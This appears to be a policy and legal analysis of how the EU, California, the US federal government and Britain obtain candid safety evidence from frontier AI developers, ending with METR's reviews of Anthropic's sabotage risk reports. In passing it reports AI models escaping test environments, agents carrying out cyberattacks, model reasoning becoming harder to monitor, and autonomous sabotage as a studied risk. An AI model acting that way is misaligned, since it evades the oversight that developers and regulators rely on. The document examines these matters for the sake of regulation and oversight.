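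The Act states these duties in general terms. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance and does not replace the law.

### The safety framework and the Model Report

Developers that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter give the AI Office two main documents. The safety framework covers how the company measures risks and decides which to accept. The Safety and Security Model Report applies that framework to a particular model and is much like a safety case.

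The developer must submit the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law forbids it to share. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version with its reasons for release. The public may therefore be using a model before the AI Office receives the full test results.

In the report, the developer describes the model, its training and its intended behavior. It must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and identify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, which are in effect some of the defeaters of its own case. It must also explain how it decided to release the model, and describe its safeguards and their limitations.

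The Code comes close to requiring developers to volunteer adverse results. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. A developer that ran twenty relevant cyberattack tests and reported only the five that the model failed would break this commitment. The random samples also let an official read more than the extracts the developer would have chosen.

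But the developer still judges which evaluations are relevant, and could leave some out in good faith. The Code also does not require the developer to present the best argument against release, whereas an applicant in an English court must present the best argument against its own application when the other side is absent.

Kodama and Chen report that signatories should have independent outside evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving testers at least twenty business days before release. The Model Report must explain why the developer chose its evaluators, or why it had none, and include any available reports from them. The AI Office can then read the evaluators' reports as well as the developer's summary. But the developer need not include reports where existing confidentiality obligations prevent it,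 and it may have written those obligations into the evaluators' contracts. The Code does not appear to give evaluators a right to check how the rest of the Model Report describes their work.

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for release no longer holds. Such grounds could include a serious incident, a near miss, or evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The duty to correct is stronger than the one in American nuclear law, which requires a company to report new information only if the company has recognised that the information is significant. Under the EU duty, an alarming result might give the company reasonable grounds for an update even if an engineer wrongly dismissed it as a glitch.

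Serious incidents have separate deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and fifteen days to report serious harm to health or property.

A developer that does not sign the Code, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that it meets its duties under Article 55, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's warning, in its guidelines, that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Non-signatories have not committed to sending a Model Report at release, so the Office may have to ask for the equivalent. The European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant developers have signed.

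### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. *Article 91* of the Act requires each request to specify the information wanted. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. It therefore can't avoid responsibility by answering through lawyers who know only part of the facts, a possibility that the American rule on lawyers' candour leaves open.

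Whether an answer is complete depends on the question, though. If the Commission asks for the full results of the tests in the Model Report, a developer can answer truthfully without mentioning a test it left out of the report. It would be better to ask every developer for a list of all the evaluations it ran on the model, including those it abandoned. Officials could ask this routinely, without suspecting that a particular test existed.

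If the developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the detailed rules. It allows the Commission to seek access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the testers' activity, so that the developer can't watch the tests, learn which weaknesses the Office is looking for, and fix only those.

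The Commission can then request corrective measures, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats these requests as requirements, which seems right because ignoring one can lead to a fine.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but oddly does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern. Apparently, even if a developer reported a dangerous weakness in its Model Report, the Commission would need to run its own evaluation before it could request a fix. Meanwhile, it could accept a voluntary commitment from the developer or take the more drastic step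 of restricting the model.

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to comply with a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

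The AI Act's negligence standard is a sensible middle position between the American patent rule, which requires intent to deceive, and the nuclear rule, which does not excuse an honest mistake. A developer whose compliance team never looked for adverse results could be fined, but one that searched properly and missed a file probably would not be.

It is less clear whether the fine for misleading information covers a Model Report that the developer sent without a formal request. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as requests under Article 91. On a narrow reading, the fine would cover only responses to those requests, and the Commission would have to prove that a misleading report breached one of the developer's other duties. The Commission could avoid this argument by formally requesting every report.

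The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. A developer that conceals a result therefore still risks a fine long after a release.

### The first requests

The AI Office began using its powers within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. The Commission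 has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

Mätzler notes that the Office called its message a "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems the Office supervises, a company does not have to answer a simple request. A developer of a general-purpose model should not assume from the title that answering is optional, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

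etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, linked the requests to incidents in which AI models had escaped from their test environments. It added that the Commission was building secure test environments of its own so that it would not depend only on developers' accounts. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

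A month later, Arab48 reported that officials were reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including some in China. It reported no finding of a breach and no penalty. Arab48 says the replies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq gives the figure of 30 for the requests about training data, so one of them has probably confused the two sets of requests. It is too early to tell whether the Office can recognise an incomplete answer.

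### How a developer can answer the Commission

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. It does not have to reply, but any reply must be correct, complete, clearly presented and not misleading. English judges demand much the same from an applicant who appears without the other party present, but these rules apply when the Commission already suspects a breach and the developer is defending itself.

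The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts acting for the developer can normally read the documents in full. They must not share the contents with the developer, and they cannot see the Commission's internal papers.

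A developer facing a corrective measure has a separate right to be heard. *Article 94*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives AI developers the same procedural rights as companies whose products the authorities inspect. Under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which sets out those rights, the authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before acting. In an emergency the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

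Under its own rules, the European Commission can also take urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act.

In an emergency of this kind, the developer is the absent party, and the later hearing serves the same purpose as the return date for a freezing order. The developer has a strong incentive to expose the Commission's mistakes there. It can also challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

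Mistakes in the developer's favour are less likely to be discovered. The Commission can accept a developer's commitments during a private dialogue and declare that it has no further grounds for action, and the Act does not give a hearing to anyone who thinks those commitments are too weak. However, if the Commission opened proceedings because of a complaint from a downstream provider (a company that builds the model into its own product), it must let that company give its views before closing the case. The Commission can also reopen a case if someone discovers that it was closed on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

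### Candour and self-incrimination

A developer might object that answering the Commission's questions would mean proving the case against itself. The leading EU authority on this objection is *Orkem v Commission*, which the Court of Justice decided in 1989. The Commission suspected plastics producers of running a cartel and ordered Orkem, a French chemical company, to answer questions about it. Orkem claimed a right not to give evidence against itself.

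The Court held that companies have no general right to silence in such an investigation. The Commission could compel Orkem to hand over documents and state facts, even if these helped to prove an infringement. But it could not compel answers that might amount to an admission, because the Commission bore the burden of proving the infringement. It could therefore ask about the circumstances of the producers' meetings and who had attended, but could not make Orkem describe concerted steps to support prices, since an answer would have admitted taking part in price fixing.

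No court has tested how *Orkem* applies to the AI Act, but a court would probably start from the same distinction, because the Commission can fine a developer for refusing to answer. Under that distinction, the Commission could demand every result from the developer's cyberattack tests and any email in which an engineer called one of them alarming. It probably could not ask why the developer had failed to reduce an unacceptable risk, because that question assumes a breach.

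The privilege therefore conflicts with candour less than it first seems, because most of the adverse evidence a regulator needs is in test logs, reports and messages, which *Orkem* does not protect. Questions about motives are harder. If an official asks why the developer stopped testing in June, the true answer may be that the launch date had arrived, and the developer could argue that saying so would admit that its evaluation was inadequate.

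The best solution is to require developers to record their reasons before release. The Commission could later demand that existing record without forcing a developer under suspicion to explain itself. But staff who expect a regulator to read their notes may write less candidly.

### Commenting on a report that outsiders cannot read

Article 78 of the Act protects confidential information. Recital 167, in the Act's preamble, extends this protection to trade secrets, other business information, intellectual property, and public and national security. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a tiered system in which narrower audiences receive sensitive information in confidence, while the public receives a summary of the training content.

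Signatories of the Code must also publish a summary of the Model Report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Outsiders can comment on this summary, but not on the full report. An evaluator whose work is described in one line of the summary cannot tell whether the AI Office received a fuller or fairer description.

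Outsiders can still send the Office evidence on their own initiative. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Office has a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, both with confidentiality measures. Kodama and Chen add that employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection against retaliation from August 2026. The whistleblower tool may well be the most useful of these routes, since employees may know what the Model Report left out.

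Volunteering documents is risky, however, because under the procedural rules anyone who does so agrees that the Commission may give others access to them during proceedings. The developer's outside lawyers could then read them in full, and the developer could receive redacted copies. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do more harm than good, but a nervous employee may not want to rely on this exception.

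The Commission can also appoint independent experts, bound by confidentiality, to evaluate a model. When assessing their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable precaution against bias, but it may rule out the people who tested the model for the developer. The Office could instead ask the developer to let those testers check the passages about their work.

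Some claims of secrecy may be exaggerated. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcement. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim and supply a version others can read. If the company fails, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These rules do not seem to cover a Model Report the developer submits before proceedings open.

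The Commission has already accepted that outside technical experts advising a developer can read unredacted files under strict conditions. It could let a few independent critics read Model Reports on similar terms. That would give the AI Office an informed second opinion before a problem led to an investigation.

### Seeing results but not choices

Martino Lena argues that even with full access to test results, the AI Office could not see the choices behind them. Her example is from the system card (a published safety summary) for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test did not show whether the model could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it preferred overestimating the model's abilities to missing a dangerous one. She considers this choice defensible, but points out that nothing in the card distinguishes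 it from a purely technical decision.

In another of her examples, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring had become, but not how much added difficulty OpenAI should have accepted.

She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers must make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principles behind it. The Office could then compare their answers and ask why one company kept making different choices from the rest, but it would not tell developers what to decide.

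The AI Office can find out more than this argument implies. Signatories already have to justify their decision to release a model, and Martino Lena accepts that parts of the Code require developers to give reasons for their risk criteria. The Commission can also request any further information it needs to assess compliance, and the AI Office can discuss internal testing with a developer before seeking access to the model. OpenAI published both choices about Astra, so the Office could have questioned either one without a taxonomy.

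But the Office struggles most with choices that the Model Report doesn't record, such as a decision to disregard a test. Under a fixed list, every developer would have to answer the same questions about when it stopped testing and which results it set aside. This is the best argument for the taxonomy. It would also get developers' reasons in writing, which might be difficult to do later because of *Orkem*.

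Developers could still learn to fill in the list with standard phrases. Safety engineers have long complained that companies do this with safety cases. The Office would need to compare some of the answers with test logs and messages from the time. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, which would make those comparisons much easier.

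## American and British arrangements for frontier AI

Officials in California and Britain lack the European Commission's power to demand an AI model and test it. California requires developers to publish information about catastrophic risk and to send the state a little more in confidence. The US federal government and Britain examine some models before release, but only those that developers agree to submit. Developers therefore control more of what American and British officials see than of what the Commission sees, so it matters more whether the law punishes selective reporting.

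### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to Kodama and Chen, the Act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places extra duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

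Most of these duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months.

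The internal-use summary is the closest thing in the Act to a confidential safety case. It may cover a model that the company's engineers use every day but outsiders have never heard of, and only the developer contributes to it. But the section does not entitle the Office to demand the assessment behind the summary or to stop the company from using the model.

### Whether a selective report breaks the law

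The Act prohibits developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

The word "misleading" covers at least some half-truths. If a developer ran twenty cyberattack tests and its transparency report described only the five that the model failed, California's Attorney General would have a good argument that the report was misleading, even if every sentence was true. The prohibition also applies to the confidential summaries, because it is not limited to public statements.

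A developer has a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that honestly thought the other fifteen tests were badly designed acted in good faith, but it would still have to show that leaving them out was reasonable. Notes written at the time would help. Similarly, the licensing team that never opened the folder containing the junior engineer's alarming result believed what it wrote, so a court would have to decide whether it should have looked harder. The defence protects an honest mistake only if it was reasonable, but it is still more generous than the nuclear rule, which makes a company liable for an honest mistake.

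A California Assembly analysis lists this defence among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

Companies are harder to punish for silence than for what they say. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the prohibition gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, but it applies less to the transparency report, which a large developer must publish.

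But a large developer has some control over what its transparency report must contain, because the report must summarise the assessments conducted under a framework that the developer writes. If an engineer runs an extra test that the framework doesn't mention, the Act does not clearly require the company to report the result. A company could therefore reduce its reporting duties by promising fewer tests, but it would have to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification.

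The transparency report must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could truthfully write that two firms tested the model for three weeks and leave out that one of them considered three weeks far too short. The evaluator could read the published report and object if its contract allowed, but it would not have that chance with an internal-use summary.

The Act requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, not only assessments made under the framework. A developer that made four assessments and summarised three would probably break the law. If it mentioned all four but reduced an alarming finding to a bland sentence, the Attorney General would have to prove that the sentence was misleading, which would require someone to compare it with the original assessment.

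The Act is weakest on corrections, because it does not expressly require a developer to correct a transparency report that turns out to be wrong. If an engineer discovered a month after release that the scoring script had marked correct answers as wrong, the defence would probably still cover the original report, since it depends on whether the statement was reasonable when the developer made it. The Attorney General could argue that leaving the report online repeats the false statement, but a rule like the surveillance court's Rule 13 would remove the doubt.

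### Redactions and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The redaction rule is sensible because readers can see that something is missing and ask about it. But nothing in it allows the remaining text to mislead. If a developer blacked out the one test that its model passed and left the nineteen failures visible, the prohibition on misleading statements should still apply.

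California's penalty clause, quoted by Kodama and Chen, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Even for a developer that has only just reached $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The European Commission can fine a developer 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a misleading answer. California could collect more if a court treated each misleading statement as a separate violation, as the nuclear regulators did with VEPCO.

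The Act bars all frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk but, oddly, the clause imposes fines only on large developers.

In practice the state will depend heavily on employees to expose selective reporting. The Act protects California-based staff who assess or manage risk if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Another state law protects all California-based employees who report that their employer has broken the Act, for instance by making misleading statements. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

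### California's plans for outside verification

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November Newsom released proposals from a panel of four experts that would go much further, making independent testing compulsory throughout training and deployment and letting the state order an emergency shutdown.

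The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The article reports that Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation group METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Assigning auditors would address this problem more directly than a registry, because an auditor that relies on a developer for its next contract has a reason to accept the developer's list of relevant tests, even if it reports honestly on every test it sees.

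The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. In a confidential review, this protection may matter as much as the shutdown power. Former employees can speak without risking their jobs, and contractors include outside evaluators, who can tell when a developer has misdescribed their work.

Newsom released the proposals the same week that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks carried out by its agents. CalMatters describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for those attacks, so the case may not settle how courts will interpret the rule on misleading statements.

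### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, dealt with deliberate omissions more directly than California's law does. It prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required. A developer that deliberately left out a bad result could have broken that rule without writing a misleading sentence. But because the rule covered only knowing violations, it would not have applied to the licensing team that never looked in the folder. California's wording is better at catching that kind of carelessness. Later amendments brought the RAISE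 Act much closer to SB 53, so the original wording is a better guide to the choice legislators faced than to what developers must do in 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits beginning in 2028, and their value will depend largely on what the auditor can see. An auditor that reads only the framework and the published reports can check whether they are consistent, but it needs the test logs and internal messages to discover what the developer left out. Commenting on a draft audit would let a developer correct real mistakes, such as a misdescribed test, but also press the auditor to soften a true criticism. The simplest protection against this pressure is to keep the draft and the comments and let the state read both.

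### The federal assessment, whose terms are secret

In August 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the federal government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The White House said it had discussed a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not plan to publish the details. People who spoke to Politico said the assessment would cover only the leading American products and exempt cheaper software.

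Safety advocates criticised the secrecy. Semafor's columnist agreed that nobody would accept secret tests for cars or medicines, but thought the critics had misunderstood the programme. In his view the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe, and the government mainly wants advance notice of what new models can do. He may be right about the programme's purpose, but if officials use the assessment to decide how to protect a power grid, they need to know whether the developer has disclosed its worst results.

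Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers have promised to include bad results in their federal submissions. An employee who sees that one is missing doesn't know whether the omission breaks any agreement. A journalist or campaign group could request the terms of any agreement under the Freedom of Information Act from an agency that holds them, and sue if it refused. The agency could then argue that the terms contain classified or confidential commercial information.

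Money also limits federal testing. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the Institute's budget. A government that can afford fewer tests has to rely more on the developer's own tests.

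### When silence is a federal crime

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction, even if the statement was voluntary. The maximum sentence is five years in prison in most cases. A developer that volunteered for a federal assessment could therefore be prosecuted for telling assessors that its model had failed every cyberattack test when it knew the model had passed one.

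The same section makes it a crime to conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". Courts generally allow a conviction for concealment only if the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. The federal appeal court in Washington applied this requirement strictly in *United States v. Safavian* (2008).

David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. In 2002 he planned to join the lobbyist Jack Abramoff on a golf trip to Scotland, and asked his agency's ethics office whether he could accept the free flight. He wrote that Abramoff had no business with the agency. He did not mention that Abramoff was interested in two properties the agency controlled, or that he had been giving Abramoff information about them. A jury convicted him of several offences, including concealment.

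Prosecutors argued that once Safavian had asked for advice, he had to disclose all the relevant facts. The appeal court disagreed and threw out the concealment convictions. It found no specific rule that required him to disclose this information to the ethics office or to the investigators who questioned him later. General ethical standards for federal employees were too vague to support a criminal conviction. The judges noted that lawyers routinely advise clients to answer an investigator's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, and did not think following this advice should be a crime.

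The court instead ordered a new trial on the charges of lying, because the trial judge had wrongly excluded expert evidence that Safavian's words might have been true in the language of government contracting. A second jury later convicted him of making false statements and obstructing justice.

Like Safavian when he asked for advice, a developer in a voluntary assessment approaches the government by choice and decides what to include. If it accurately describes five of its twenty tests and omits the rest, prosecutors would struggle to prove criminal concealment unless a specific rule required it to report them all. They would also struggle to prove a false statement, because everything the developer wrote was true. An English judge, by contrast, would expect an applicant in a one-sided hearing to volunteer the other fifteen tests. The *Safavian* judges were right to demand a clearer rule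 before someone could be sent to prison, but their decision means that the general criminal law cannot replace a disclosure duty written for AI assessments.

The government could close much of this gap without a new law. Courts have found that government forms, like statutes and regulations, can create a duty to disclose. Federal assessors could use a form to ask every developer for a list of all the cyberattack tests it had run on the model, including abandoned ones, and require a senior employee to certify that the list was complete. Leaving out a known test would then make the signed statement false. Section 1001 would not cover an omission the signatory didn't know about, since it punishes only knowing and willful conduct. The company would still have a reason to check with its engineers before anyone signed.

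### Britain's AI Security Institute

According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September 2026 that the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has no statutory power. The committee also said that no British regulator can test an AI system before release or block a release that poses an unacceptable risk.

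The government had resisted giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it planned to do so, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the technology department that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This works tolerably for a bank's credit-scoring tool, which a financial regulator already has reason to inspect, but badly for a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a hospital, because no single regulator is responsible for examining it before release.

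*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 9 September 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the Institute. The news prompted fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. British law did not require Anthropic to submit the model or to explain its refusal.

English criminal law leaves a gap similar to the American one. Under the Fraud Act 2006, failing to disclose information can be fraud only if the person has a legal duty to disclose it. The Act is a little stricter about half-truths, because it treats a statement as false if it is misleading and the person making it knows it might be. But prosecutors must also prove dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property or to cause someone else to lose it. That would be hard to prove against a developer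 that gave the Institute a flattering selection of results.

### What "Guardrails for growth" recommends

In October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees describe why they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it explained in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Officials from the Institute and the government appeared last. In a confidential review, a company normally doesn't have to answer evidence that insiders have already given. The committee could hold this exchange in public because it was examining company practices in general, not the secret details of one model.

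The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. It also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's "Guardrails for growth", published on 18 November, listed the lack of independent verification and of safety evidence before release among ten gaps in British law. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and complete an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deployment. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a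 new assessment.

A duty to substantiate a claim is narrower than a duty of full and frank disclosure. A developer could substantiate its claim with the five favourable tests without mentioning the other fifteen. The independent evaluators might find the problem, but only if "meaningful access" includes the developer's earlier results as well as the model. Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring the developer to disclose any evidence that weakens its claim.

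The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the Institute, with powers to require independent verification, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and the Institute would supply technical evidence. Keeping the two bodies separate may encourage developers to speak more freely to the Institute's researchers, who could not punish them. But the regulator would gain little from this unless the Institute could pass on what it learned. If the Institute had promised a developer confidentiality, the regulator might prohibit or approve a model without knowing about the Institute's worst finding. The bill would need to settle what the Institute could pass on before developers began to share material with either body.

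The committee also wants the public to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and "with what right of challenge". The last phrase could mean a developer's right to appeal against a prohibition, or an outsider's right to contest an approval. Only an outsider's right would help the regulator discover that a developer had understated a risk.

Even a new law would give Britain limited powers. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could threaten to keep a model off the British market, but the developer might launch elsewhere first. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem because their developer cannot reliably recall them once people have copied them. A duty to correct the record after release achieves very little for these models, so the regulator needs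 the adverse evidence before release.

### The government's response

Before the committee reported, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told its chair in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal response would be due in mid-January 2027.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees. He called for international agreement on four guardrails. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, these include that developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. The Institute will publish details of new international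 standards before the next G20 meeting.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee and questioned Burnham at the hearing, was pleased and wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that the Prime Minister had picked up many of the report's principles. But Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, while the committee had asked for a regulator that could compel both.

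## Voluntary outside reviews of AI safety reports

Some AI developers already voluntarily let outsiders criticise their safety arguments. The fullest record comes from Anthropic, which since 2025 has given the evaluation group METR confidential material and let it publish its opinion. METR had no power to demand documents or block a release, but its staff understood the technical argument well enough to notice gaps and ask about them, which the judges who approved the surveillance of Carter Page could hardly do.

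METR reviewed documents called risk reports, which work much like safety cases. In the pilot report, written in the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

### What METR saw, and what it asked for

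METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that ran from 20 August to late October. Anthropic gave METR the full draft of the risk report, the version it planned to publish, and a critical review by one of its own teams. It also shared sample data from its tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. METR could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also had permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo found when it tested an early version of Opus 4. In most confidential reviews, an evaluator with a different result has no way to reach the reviewer.

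METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked the company to confirm each one with a short explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the limits of the model's dangerous abilities. This request comes close to the English duty of full and frank disclosure but covers only what the company already knew.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that those who knew the facts could notice any errors. This safeguard takes little effort, and a similar one might have caught the FBI's flattering description of Christopher Steele's record.

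As a further check, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's, but one interview is very little evidence.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into successive models. The checklist's questions are public, but METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

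### Two answers that changed

One of those replies turned out to be doubtful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this text for signs of problems. The text is less trustworthy if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that it might not have been. The company revised parts of the report and later published information about the issue alongside another model.

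Anthropic had not looked hard enough until somebody asked a second question, but nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. The American nuclear regulator would probably have given the company less credit for finding this error than for finding one unprompted.

The other correction took two reviews. In early 2026, Anthropic reported on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none thought it could. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that this somewhat overstated the result. Three employees had originally said such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. According to METR, all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

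METR's earlier review repeated a mistake in the company's summary while criticising the sentence that contained it. For its next review, METR received more information about the follow-ups and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore called the summary inaccurate. An expert reviewer who relies on a developer's description of its evidence can easily pass on an error in that description.

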